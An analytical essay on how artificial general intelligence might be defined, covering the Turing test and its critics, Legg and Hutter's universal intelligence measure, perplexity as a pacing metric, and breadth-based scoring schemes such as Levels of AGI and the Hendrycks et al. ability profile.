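People also fail the test. At a Loebner Prize contest, some judges took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, well-composed paragraphs full of information. In the three-party test, a judge who picks the machine as the human rejects a real person. This happened in most of the games GPT-4.5 played with a persona. If passing were necessary for general intelligence, we would have to doubt whether the rejected people had it.

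### Birds and aeroplanes

The Loebner example comes from *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (1995), in which the AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford also compare AI with the history of flight. Early designers of flying machines gave them beaks and flapping wings. This was reasonable when nobody knew how birds flew, because any feature might have been essential. But progress became rapid only when engineers stopped copying birds and set themselves separate goals, such as lift, stability and control. The Wright brothers achieved these goals by means no bird uses, including launch catapults and vertical fins. Engineers discovered the airfoil, the wing shape that produces lift, by experimenting with artificial wings, and people recognised it in a gull's wing only afterwards.

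Aeroplanes fly faster and higher than any bird, though they can't land on a branch or scoop a fish out of the sea. Hayes and Ford write that "no aircraft will pass the Turing Test for flight". They think disguising a computer's unhuman talents so that it passes as human is like gluing a beak and feathers onto an aeroplane. They call a program built to win Turing's game "an artificial con artist", because it would have to constantly monitor the impression it was making.

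The comparison with flight is incomplete because we can define flying without mentioning birds, and so check whether an aeroplane does it, but AI researchers have no agreed definition of general intelligence. They are in the same position as French's islanders, who resorted to the seagull because they had no such definition of flight. Hayes and Ford are right that imitation is a poor goal once we can say what we want a machine to achieve, but they leave that for us to define.

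For some intellectual tasks this is easy. Given a map of towns and the cost of every cable that a company could lay between them, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that connects all the towns. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, November 2026) gives a method that finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, known as linear time, without making random choices. An earlier method also ran in linear time but relied on random choices. The best earlier method without them missed linear time by a factor that grows extremely slowly with the size of the network.

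In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) calls this a huge problem that had been open for decades. He quotes Khanna, Putterman and Song's statement that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra generated the paper's main ideas "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The three then verified, simplified and clarified the work.

People can check whether the method finds the cheapest network in the stated time without knowing whether the model that devised it sounds human. In a Turing test, a machine that produced such a method on request would probably give itself away, since most people would say they had no idea how to do it. The result alone isn't evidence of general intelligence, any more than Deep Blue's chess was. But it would be strange for a definition of AGI to give a lot of weight to convincing slang and none to this achievement.

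### In defence of the test

The best argument that passing would be sufficient is in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Can Machines Think?* (2004; first published 1985). Dennett thinks that an unrestricted conversation is a quick and easy way to detect very broad competence. He compares it with a test for a great city, which a city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional sport and eat a particular elaborate fish dish for lunch. A city that can offer all of these on a random day will almost certainly offer thousands of other things, so the visitor can recognise a great city in a day, even though serving the fish isn't what makes it great.

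A single sentence can test a lot of knowledge. In an example Dennett takes from the computer scientist Terry Winograd, a committee refuses a group a parade permit because "they" advocated violence. Readers know that "they" means the group. If "advocated" becomes "feared", "they" means the committee. The grammar is the same in both sentences, so readers must be using what they know about committees and protesters. A judge in the Turing test can ask hundreds of such questions on any subject, and a machine's builders can't prepare for them all.

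In 1637 Descartes argued that a machine might utter words but could never arrange them to answer whatever people said to it. In the foreword to Epstein, Roberts and Beber's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008), Dennett suggests that Turing may have borrowed his test from Descartes, and says it was meant as a "conversation-stopper" for sceptics.

Dennett's argument is convincing when the judge asks probing questions. A judge who only makes small talk learns very little about a machine, like a visitor who only checks whether the city has a café. But the question about the parade permit, like the invented card game, works just as well if the judge knows which player is the machine. Dennett's argument therefore supports open questioning, which a capability criterion can use too. A machine that failed to pass as human might still answer every question correctly.

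The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thought that typed conversation was too narrow a test. In *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (1991) he proposed a Total Turing Test, in which a machine must do everything that real people can do with objects and with one another, in a way that people can't distinguish from how real people do it. The machine may look like a robot, because Harnad thought that films had made audiences used to sympathetic robots. He accepted Searle's argument that a mindless system could pass the typed test, and he did not claim that passing the Total Turing Test would guarantee a mind. But he argued that we judge whether other people have minds by what they do, so if a robot could do all of it, we would have no basis for treating the robot differently.

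Harnad's Total Turing Test is much better evidence of general ability than a conversation is, because it would include making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, comforting a child and repairing a bicycle. French (2000) argues in *Peeking behind the screen* that typed questions can already reveal physical differences between the players, but learning that a player has an unusual body doesn't show what it can do with its hands. However, the Total Turing Test makes the problem of necessity worse, because a robot surgeon with four perfectly steady hands would have to use only two of them and make them tremble slightly to pass. If we drop Harnad's requirement that a machine do things the way people do and keep his list of what people can do, we get a very broad capability criterion.

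### Prepared answers and capability criteria

That criterion would still judge the robot by its outward results, so Block's argument applies to it too. He points out that an intelligent being could have eyes that divide the world into a finite number of black and white dots, like a newspaper photograph. It could then receive only a finite number of image sequences in a lifetime, and the same is true of the other senses. In principle, programmers could list a suitable action for every sequence. A robot with this list would act as intelligently as a person in every possible situation. It would pass Harnad's test, and it would also do every job and cognitive task as well as a person could.

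The list could contain answers that no programmer knew. Block remarks that his machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come about by a cosmic accident. So the list could contain the minimum spanning tree of every network up to some enormous size, and the machine could print the right one instantly, even if nobody had devised a method for finding it.

A table of answers lacks a method for working out new ones, as multiplication shows. A table of the products of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would need about 8 × 10¹⁹ entries, and one for eleven-digit numbers would need a hundred times as many. A pupil who knows long multiplication needs 100 single-digit multiplications for a pair of ten-digit numbers and 121 for a pair of eleven-digit numbers. The pupil and the table give the same answers within the table's range, but only the pupil can multiply numbers outside it.

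A definition that demanded success on tasks of any length would exclude people, as Block observes, because they have finite memories and eventually die. Replying to Block at a conference in 1978, Dennett suggested instead that sensible behaviour should count as intelligence only if the machine avoids an exponential explosion, in which each further step of a task multiplies the resources it needs. Block answered that this condition is ambiguous. People might not qualify if the machine has to avoid such growth altogether, because our own methods may only keep it manageable for the problems we actually meet. But if that is enough, a cleverly compressed table might qualify too.

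Block also argued that accepting such an amendment concedes his main point, since it means judging a machine partly by what goes on inside it. He is right, so Morris and colleagues' principle that a definition of AGI should concern capabilities rather than processes needs an exception. The exception can be small, because a definition can exclude machines that look everything up without requiring other machines to think like people. Block himself imagines Martians who trade with us and write for our journals, but whose minds turn out to work quite differently from ours, and he says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent.

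Block suspects that some other machines would also behave intelligently without being intelligent, such as a computer that predicts what a person would type by calculating the movement of every particle in the person's body. A definition of AGI has less reason to exclude this computer, because when given a problem that nobody had prepared it for, it would do whatever the person would have done, including learn.

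To exclude the look-up table, a definition has to consider what the system contained before it was given the task. It could limit how much prepared material a system may use for a given range of tasks, or it could give credit only for tasks whose answers were not already in the system. Under the second rule, a complete table would get no credit, and neither would Almanac for questions it had stored. François Chollet's definition, which concerns how efficiently a system acquires new skills, takes prior knowledge into account in this way. But testers can apply either rule to a real system only if they can find out what its builders put into it.

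## Can general intelligence be defined with no reference to humans?

The most ambitious attempt to define general intelligence without mentioning people is a mathematical formula in *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007). Legg and Hutter wanted one scale for humans, dogs, flies, robots and programs without bodies. IQ was unsuitable because it compares people with each other, and some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude.

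*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes how some 70 informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers led to a definition of intelligence as how well an agent can achieve goals across many different environments. This definition owes a lot to human intelligence, but it doesn't set a human level of ability or require the agent to behave like a human.

### Agents, environments and rewards

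An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a rat or a program. The environment is whatever responds to those actions. After each action, it returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because they couldn't assume that a machine would understand instructions, just as animal researchers use food because animals don't. The drawback, which they acknowledge, is that an agent may score badly either because it can't solve the task or because it never learned what the task was.

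Suppose there are three environments, each a box with a left, a middle and a right button, only one of which ever gives a reward. One agent always presses left, so it collects the whole reward from the first box and nothing from the other two. A second agent tries all the buttons before settling on the one that gives a reward, so it collects only half the reward from each box because it misses the rest while searching.

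Legg and Hutter's formula combines an agent's results into a single score:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. The agent's "universal intelligence", Υ, is the sum (Σ) of reward times weight over every environment that a computer program could produce.

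The formula needs unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments, and the total could be infinite if they counted equally. Simple environments count most because Legg and Hutter wanted to favour agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Some human intelligence tests also reward this preference. In Raven's progressive matrices, people have to continue a series of shapes, and the correct answer follows the simplest pattern. An environment whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long has a weight of about 1 in 10³⁰¹, so it matters only in combination with the many others whose programs are about as long.

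Suppose the shortest programs for the three boxes are one, two and three bits long (real programs would be much longer). The weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The agent that always presses left scores 1 × 1/2, or 0.5. The agent that searches for the correct button scores 0.5 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8), or 0.4375. The specialist, which learns nothing, therefore outscores the generalist. In the full sum, the generalist could make up the difference in other environments.

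*Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) points out that the definition places "no restrictions on the internal workings of the agent", so it doesn't exclude Block's look-up table. An agent's total reward is finite, so a table that listed the agent's action for every possible history up to some distant point would score almost as well as the agent.

### The choice of programming language

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Suppose a second language needs three bits for the box whose left button gives a reward and one bit for the box whose right button does. The specialist's box now has weight 1/8, so the specialist's score falls from 0.5 to 0.125. The generalist still scores 0.4375 and now ranks first, although neither agent has changed.

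Anyone who uses the formula must therefore first choose a reference machine, an idealised computer that fixes the language for measuring programs. This choice changes Kolmogorov complexity by no more than a constant, because a program in one language can run in another with a translator in front of it. A few extra bits hardly matter when we compress a long text. But the formula uses complexity as an exponent, so a translator of only 100 bits, about a dozen typed characters, could change a weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or roughly 10³⁰.

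The choice of reference machine can have drastic consequences, as Leike and Hutter proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). Their method applies, for example, to an agent that always presses left. Suppose an environment behaves normally while the agent presses left, but gives no further reward once it presses anything else. If this environment has a very short program on the chosen reference machine, it carries most of the weight. Always pressing left is then the best policy, unless that policy earns almost no reward.

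Leike and Hutter showed that any agent following a computable rule can score as close as we like to the maximum if we choose a suitable reference machine. With another choice, AIXI, the idealised agent that gets the top score on the original machine, scores as close as we like to the minimum. They conclude that the score, which Hutter helped to invent, is "entirely subjective". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) similarly shows that for any single environment, we can find a reference machine that makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on that environment.

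These machines are contrived, so a defender of the formula could insist on a natural one. Legg and Hutter suggested using the machine with the fewest internal states. We could also require a short translator between the chosen machine and some standard one, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) objects that we would then have to choose the standard machine. This objection seems right, but it shows only that the score is arbitrary. The definition still doesn't refer to humans, since Martians who adopted the same reference machine would rank all agents as we do. However, somebody has to choose the machine, because mathematics doesn't determine which one to adopt.

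### Can we avoid choosing the tasks?

If one agent did at least as well as another in every environment and better in some, it would rank higher whatever the weights, and we wouldn't need a reference machine. But Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent is better than any other in this way across all computable environments. For any agent, however foolish, some environment rewards exactly what it does and penalizes everything else. For example, if only the left button gives a reward, no agent can beat one that always presses left.

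A similar point applies to learning, as the "no free lunch" theorems show. Suppose a learner sees the digits 0, 0, 0 and has to predict whether the next is 0 or 1. If all four-digit binary sequences are equally likely, 0001 is as likely as 0000, so predicting 0 is no better than predicting 1. The same is true after any other three digits, so every method of prediction is right half the time on average. A learner can do better only if some sequences are more likely than others and its method favours those. Most people would predict another 0 because they expect patterns to continue. Legg and Hutter's weights build in a similar expectation.

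*The Relativity of AGI*, published in January 2026, concludes that a system can be an AGI only relative to a distribution of tasks, meaning a set of tasks and the probability of each. According to the paper, anyone who calls a system an AGI must also specify how the tasks are scored and what resources the system may use. The paper presents these conclusions as theorems, but several of the proofs establish less than it claims.

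Its first theorem states that an agent may count as an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another. The proof gives all the probability to one task that the agent does well, then to one that it does badly, and sets the pass mark between the two scores. By this reasoning, the chess computer Deep Blue would be an AGI if every task were a game of chess. The theorem is a good reason to specify the tasks, but nobody would test generality with just one, and the proof doesn't show that the verdict would differ between two reasonably varied sets of tasks.

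The paper also claims that arbitrarily small changes in the distribution can remove an agent's AGI status. Suppose an AGI may fail at up to 5 per cent of tasks, and an agent fails at 1 per cent. The agent keeps its status until we replace about 4 per cent of the tasks with ones it always fails. The theorem covers only changes larger than the permitted failure rate, so the claim about arbitrarily small changes doesn't follow from it. The proof that no agent can be robust against every kind of disturbance contains a related mistake. It treats any damage as a failure, although the paper's definition of robustness tolerates some.

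Another theorem correctly states that the lowest weighted average an agent can get on a finite set of tasks, whatever the weights, is its score on its worst task. Passing under every weighting therefore requires passing every task, which is a very strict standard for a large set of tasks. This does not support the paper's inference that no pass mark can apply regardless of the weights. For example, an agent that scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on three tasks passes under any weighting if the pass mark is 0.6.

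The paper's boldest claim is that no program could reliably certify which systems are AGIs. This claim relies on Rice's theorem, which states that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether what the program computes has a given non-trivial property. Rice's theorem covers programs that may run forever, whereas the paper's agents must work within a fixed budget. If the tasks are also finite in number and length, a tester can run the agent on all of them and calculate its score.

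The paper is still right that "general" has no definite meaning until we specify which tasks count and how much, as the three boxes already show. But a definition can meet this requirement by stating its tasks and weights, so the result doesn't make the concept of AGI incoherent.

### From the formula to a test

Legg and Hutter hoped for a definition that would also be "practically realisable as an effective intelligence test". Their formula doesn't meet that goal, because no computer can calculate it. To find the shortest program that produces an environment, we would have to know what all the shorter programs do. Some of them never finish, and no general method can identify which. The formula therefore doesn't give us a score for any current AI system.

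*Tests of Machine Intelligence* suggests replacing Kolmogorov complexity with Levin's Kt, which counts a program's running time as well as its length. We can calculate Kt because a program that runs for too long can't be the best candidate, so we can stop checking it. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* also looks for a version that testers could use, since the original is "only a theoretical definition".

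A tester can approximate the weights by sampling. If the tester flips a coin to choose each bit of a program, any particular ten-bit program has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰, so a shorter program is more likely to come up than a longer one. The tester can then run the agent in each environment for a limited time and average its rewards. But the tester still has to choose a programming language and a time limit, and the ranking may depend on both.

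*Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) proposes games as a more practical set of environments. Games have clear scores and require many different skills. But people designed most existing games to suit human eyes, hands and patience, so a test that used them would bring a reference to humans back in through the choice of tasks. A program that generated games at random could avoid this, but its designers would have to decide what kinds of games it could generate.

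### Predicting text

A much more practical measure became prominent in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that AI developers compare their models by perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text that it hasn't seen in training. At each point in the text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A perplexity of 4 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely tokens, so a lower perplexity is better. Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, which they call the loss.

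Pachocki sees a language model as essentially a compressor. A model that predicts a text well can store it in less space by giving short codes to the most likely continuations. This connects perplexity with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a text, because that program is the text's best possible compression.

Prediction also avoids the worst of the reference-machine problem. A predictor that starts with bad assumptions can correct itself because it receives the true next symbol whatever it predicted. Leike and Hutter explain that changing the reference machine adds only a limited number of errors to an ideal predictor's total. By contrast, an agent that expects disaster from the middle button may never press it, and so never learn that it was wrong.

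According to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026), OpenAI published perplexity results for 13 of its models, starting with GPT-3.5, which scored about 0.99 on the logarithmic scale. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A benchmark stops being informative when the best systems all score close to 100 per cent, but perplexity could still show this difference in pace, and it doesn't require a judge.

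Pachocki offered perplexity as a way to set limits that developers would agree not to cross until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI, not as a definition of AGI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on 30 November for limits of this kind on how far AI may surpass people. But the calculation of perplexity doesn't show where human ability lies on the scale. To find which score corresponds to "smarter than people", we would have to give models and people other tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

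Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan called loss "an excellent research tool" but pointed out that it measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve scientific problems, write code and act as an assistant. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Mowshowitz observes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart.

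Perplexity alone cannot define general intelligence, because two systems can predict equally well while one can do far more than the other, and a definition of AGI has to distinguish between them. Legg and Hutter's formula is at least designed to do so, because it scores the results of an agent's actions.

Perplexity can also be manipulated. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, remark that developers could surely build a very capable model without using the letter "Z". Such a model would presumably be bad at predicting ordinary text that contained the letter, so its perplexity would make it look less capable than it was. Even if nobody cheats, scores are hard to compare between companies, which use different data and divide text into tokens differently.

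### Does predicting human text escape the human reference?

A language model that predicts human text isn't limited to human ability. Suppose a chemist mixes two substances and writes down what happens. The chemist only has to watch, but a model that predicts the next line of the notebook has to know some chemistry or work out the result. A model could become better at this than any chemist, which would lower its perplexity.

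But a model also gets a better perplexity score by predicting people's mistakes. The witness in Turing's sample exchange gets an addition wrong, and a model that gave the correct sum a high probability would score worse on that text than one that gave the error a high probability. A model that predicted human conversation perfectly could also produce conversation with the same statistical patterns, so a judge would find it very hard to identify as a machine. Perplexity on human text is therefore closer to the imitation criterion than its mathematical form suggests.

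The choice of text, much like the choice of reference machine, determines which knowledge counts and how much. Harbour, the imaginary port system that communicates only in tables and diagrams, would be bad at predicting novels, however quickly it learned new jobs. OpenAI tests on a sample of its own source code, which reduces the role of slang and small talk. But programmers choose names and write comments for other people to read, and predicting those also improves a model's score.

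We could instead test how well a system predicts data that people didn't write, such as weather readings or the movements of stars. This would remove human habits from the data. But a system could predict the weather very well and be unable to do anything else. A test of generality would therefore need many kinds of data, and we would again have to decide which to include and how much each should count.

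## Can AGI be defined by breadth of ability, with people only as the yardstick?

Any test of generality needs a list of tasks, and mathematics alone doesn't supply one. Definitions of AGI by breadth use the many things people do with their minds. Under these definitions, a machine is general to the extent that it can do those things as well as people do, even if it does them differently.

### Performance and generality

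The best-known definition of this kind is "Levels of AGI", which Morris and colleagues proposed after examining nine earlier definitions of AGI. They rejected the Turing test because language models already passed some versions of it, and because in practice it often shows how easy it is to fool people. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that the leading chatbots were already AGIs because they could handle so many subjects, tasks and languages. Morris and colleagues agreed that breadth matters, but replied that a model also has to be good at the tasks, and that one whose code or mathematics is often wrong isn't good enough.

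They therefore rate systems on two separate scales. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. The table shows their ratings from September 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
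| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None yet |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None yet |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

A general system must perform at a given level on most cognitive tasks to be rated at that level. Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT Competent at short essays and simple programming, but Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics. They did not require physical tasks, but they treated the ability to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help as essential to generality. A system qualifies once it can do the tasks, even if nobody has deployed it.

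The name "Emerging AGI" has caused some confusion. Morris and colleagues thought that "Competent AGI" best matched most earlier ideas of AGI, so a system can have "AGI" in its rating without being what the term had usually meant. They rated language models as Competent Narrow AI for a few tasks and as Emerging AGI overall, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that they placed current systems at "Competent" narrow AI and not at any level of genuine AGI.

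Comparing a machine with skilled adults also sets a higher standard than it may seem. Half of all accountants are at or above the median for accountants, and the same is true of translators and bridge players, but hardly anyone is in the better half of all three groups. If the list contained many specialised tasks like these, no human would be a Competent AGI. Morris and colleagues concede that individual people perform unevenly and are still generally intelligent. Their standard makes sense for a machine meant to replace many specialists, but a definition of general intelligence shouldn't exclude people, its clearest example. A list of everyday tasks would avoid this problem, but Morris and colleagues haven't settled which tasks to include.

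They don't always follow their own rule, either. The rule requires comparing an image generator with people who have learned to draw, but they rated DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw.

### Degrees of generality

The ratings have five levels of performance above "No AI", but only two categories of generality, narrow and general. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) argues instead that generality "manifests in degrees rather than as a binary property". It proposes six grades, from 0 for a system that can't do any task to 5 for one that can do every human cognitive task. The Go program AlphaGo gets a 1 because it has mastered a single game. Waymo's self-driving car gets a 2 for a group of closely related tasks, and ChatGPT-3.5 gets a 3 for tasks in several different domains. For a 4, a system must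 be able to do tasks in a majority of human cognitive domains.

The objection is right about the table, but it is less of a problem for the definition behind it, since a range of tasks can be wider or narrower. The new grades are also coarse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets a 3, the same as ChatGPT-3.5, although Claude could do much more. Whether a system has mastered a majority of domains also depends on how we count them. If law and medicine are one domain each, a system that knows only law has mastered half of them, but if we divide medicine into nine specialities, it has mastered only a tenth.

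### Ten abilities at 10 per cent each

*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025, defines AGI as an AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" at least equal those of a well-educated adult. It counts abilities using a list from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a psychological theory that underlies most modern intelligence tests.

Psychologists arrived at this theory through factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. For example, people who can repeat a long string of digits also tend to be good at repeating a list of words, so psychologists attribute both results to one ability, working memory. In the theory, general intelligence is at the top, broad abilities such as working memory are below it, and many narrower abilities are below those.

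Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and made each worth 10 per cent of the total score. The table shows how many points out of ten they gave two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025), for each ability.

| Ability | Examples of what is tested | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history, common sense | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding a document, finding typing errors | 6 | 10 |
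| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar puzzles, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Reversing a list, following a long film | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling yesterday's conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising, making and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
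| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, keeping a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading quickly, reacting to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability is divided into narrower ones, each worth its own points. On-the-spot reasoning, for instance, has four points for induction (finding the rule behind a pattern), two for deduction, two for understanding what other people know, and one each for planning and for adapting to feedback. In one sample question, a shopper picks up a sealed can of crisps that have gone mouldy, and the system has to say whether she is likely to know about the mould. In a planning question, the system has to plan a 14-day trip to three cities, using only direct flights and reaching one of the cities in time to meet a friend.

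GPT-5 improved greatly in mathematics and reasoning, but still scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Some of its other scores also include zeros for individual parts. It got no points for reasoning about images and none of the four points available for avoiding invented facts. A sample question for the latter is how Napoleon won his South African campaign, and the correct answer is that he never fought there.

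These scores date from October 2025, and the definition's website lists no others, so they don't cover the models of late 2026. When they published the scores, Hendrycks and colleagues thought it unlikely that any system would reach 100 per cent within a year.

Testers score the tasks by hand. Hendrycks and colleagues use existing benchmarks as illustrations, but they usually treat a good result on one as necessary but not sufficient for passing a task. This makes it harder to raise the score by training on a particular set of questions. But they accept that different testers may reach different totals, so the definition only partly meets the demand that a verdict shouldn't depend on who applies it.

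### Jagged profiles

A system with ten points for mathematics and none for memory has a jagged profile, which means it is very good at some things and very bad at others. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, describe leading models as reaching expert level on many difficult tasks while failing at others that most people find simple. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, adds that models keep failing in confusing ways even as they improve.

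*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that the gaps will disappear as models improve. It represents the truth as a rough line, like the outline of a mountain range. An AI system is given the height of the line at scattered points and must estimate the rest. A better system has more points, so its average error is smaller, but the points are still scattered unevenly and some wide gaps remain between them.

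Users run into the wide gaps more often than the average width would suggest. Suppose there are two gaps, 1 kilometre and 9 kilometres wide, with an average width of 5 kilometres. A question about a random place between the points has a nine in ten chance of falling in the wider gap, so the average width of the gap that a user meets is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9, or 8.2 kilometres. This result applies to an idealised system, and real ones may have gaps for reasons other than chance. GPT-5, for example, scored zero for memory storage because it had no adequate way of keeping what it learned from one conversation to the next.

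### Can a strength make up for a weakness?

Adding up the scores hides uneven abilities. A system with 100 per cent in nine abilities and zero in the tenth averages 90 per cent. If the missing ability is memory storage, the system could perform brilliantly all day and remember none of it the next morning. Hendrycks and colleagues give this example and recommend reporting the whole profile as well as the total. They also compare the mind to an engine whose power depends on its weakest parts, which seems to be an argument against adding the scores at all.

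The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, gives the system without a memory 90 per cent. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so the system's zero for memory reduces its overall score to 0 per cent.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a score that combines these two means with others. They all belong to one family:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

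Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the scores for the ten abilities, as fractions of 1, and p sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalises weak abilities even more. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1. GPT-5 scores 24 per cent on this measure and GPT-4 scores 7 per cent. (Fourati gives GPT-5 an arithmetic mean of 58 per cent, one point more than the original total.)

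The combined score depends on which number replaces a zero. Calculating the harmonic mean would mean dividing by any zero score, so Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth. This gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 per cent, although with a true zero it would be 0. If we use one hundredth instead, the geometric mean rises to about 39 per cent and the combined score to about 36. We can't tell from the original tests which replacement is better, because testers give whole points out of ten, and an ability at 1 per cent of the human standard would probably get the same zero as one that was absent.

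Fourati also considers what would happen if GPT-5's memory storage improved from 0 to 30 per cent and nothing else changed. The arithmetic mean would rise from 58 to 61 per cent, and the combined score, by the formula above, would rise from 24 to about 55. It is hard to believe that this one change would more than double the system's general intelligence, though a large increase is reasonable because a modest memory would make a big difference to what the system could do.

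As further support, Fourati points out that two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18 and 10 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult set of visual puzzles, and that these results are closer to GPT-5's 24 per cent than to 58 per cent. This is weak evidence, because the percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard they are, and easier puzzles could have produced a score near 58.

A severe penalty for one missing ability also gives the wrong result for some people. A professor deaf from birth might get no points for auditory processing. Even with full marks for the other nine abilities, the professor would have a geometric mean of 0 and a score of about 38 per cent on Fourati's measure, but is clearly generally intelligent. The professor can read a transcript instead of listening to a lecture, whereas someone who couldn't form new memories would have trouble with almost any job lasting more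 than a day.

Neither the arithmetic mean nor Fourati's score can distinguish these cases, because both treat all ten abilities alike. A better rule would set a minimum for the abilities that nearly every task requires and let strengths make up for weaknesses in the rest. Somebody would have to decide which abilities belong in which group, but choosing equal weights is also a decision, and Hendrycks and colleagues admit that other weights could be reasonable.

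Burnell and colleagues, in Google DeepMind's later work on measuring AGI, score ten "faculties" separately instead of calculating a total. These overlap with the abilities above but also include attention, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). Testers would give the machine and a large sample of people the same tasks, under the same conditions and with the same tools, then report the percentage of people the machine outperforms in each faculty. A machine that lagged behind people in any one faculty would lack the full generality of human intelligence, however well it did in the others.

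Burnell and colleagues write that a machine above the human median in all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the machine may outperform a different half each time. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 (2¹⁰) would be above the median in all ten. People who do well in one faculty tend to do well in others, so the real share must be larger, but it would still be well below half. As a definition of general intelligence, this standard would exclude most people, and a lower minimum in each faculty would fit them better.

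The published profiles are of imaginary systems, so this method hasn't yet produced a result for a real one. Several faculties also lacked good tests when Google DeepMind announced the framework in March 2026, and it offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions (such as planning) and social cognition.

### Which people are the yardstick?

The term "human-level" doesn't specify which people a system is compared with, and the groups used in these definitions differ enough to change the result. Suppose a system drafts contracts better than 95 per cent of adults who finished secondary school, but better than only 30 per cent of lawyers who draft contracts for a living. It would rank near the top of the general sample that Burnell and colleagues propose. Morris and colleagues would compare it with the lawyers, so it would fall short of their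 Competent level. Hendrycks and colleagues wouldn't test it on contracts at all, because they exclude specialised professional skills.

Testers can still apply each definition consistently because it names its group, just as they can measure distance consistently in either kilometres or miles.

The "well-educated adult" is less definite than it sounds, though. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that a score of 100 per cent represents someone who has mastered everything in their tests, not just anyone with a college degree. Most graduates would presumably score less, but the paper doesn't report human scores. Without them, we can't tell whether GPT-5's 57 per cent was far below a typical graduate's score or fairly close to it. We also can't check whether the definition counts ordinary people as generally intelligent, which any definition of AGI should do.

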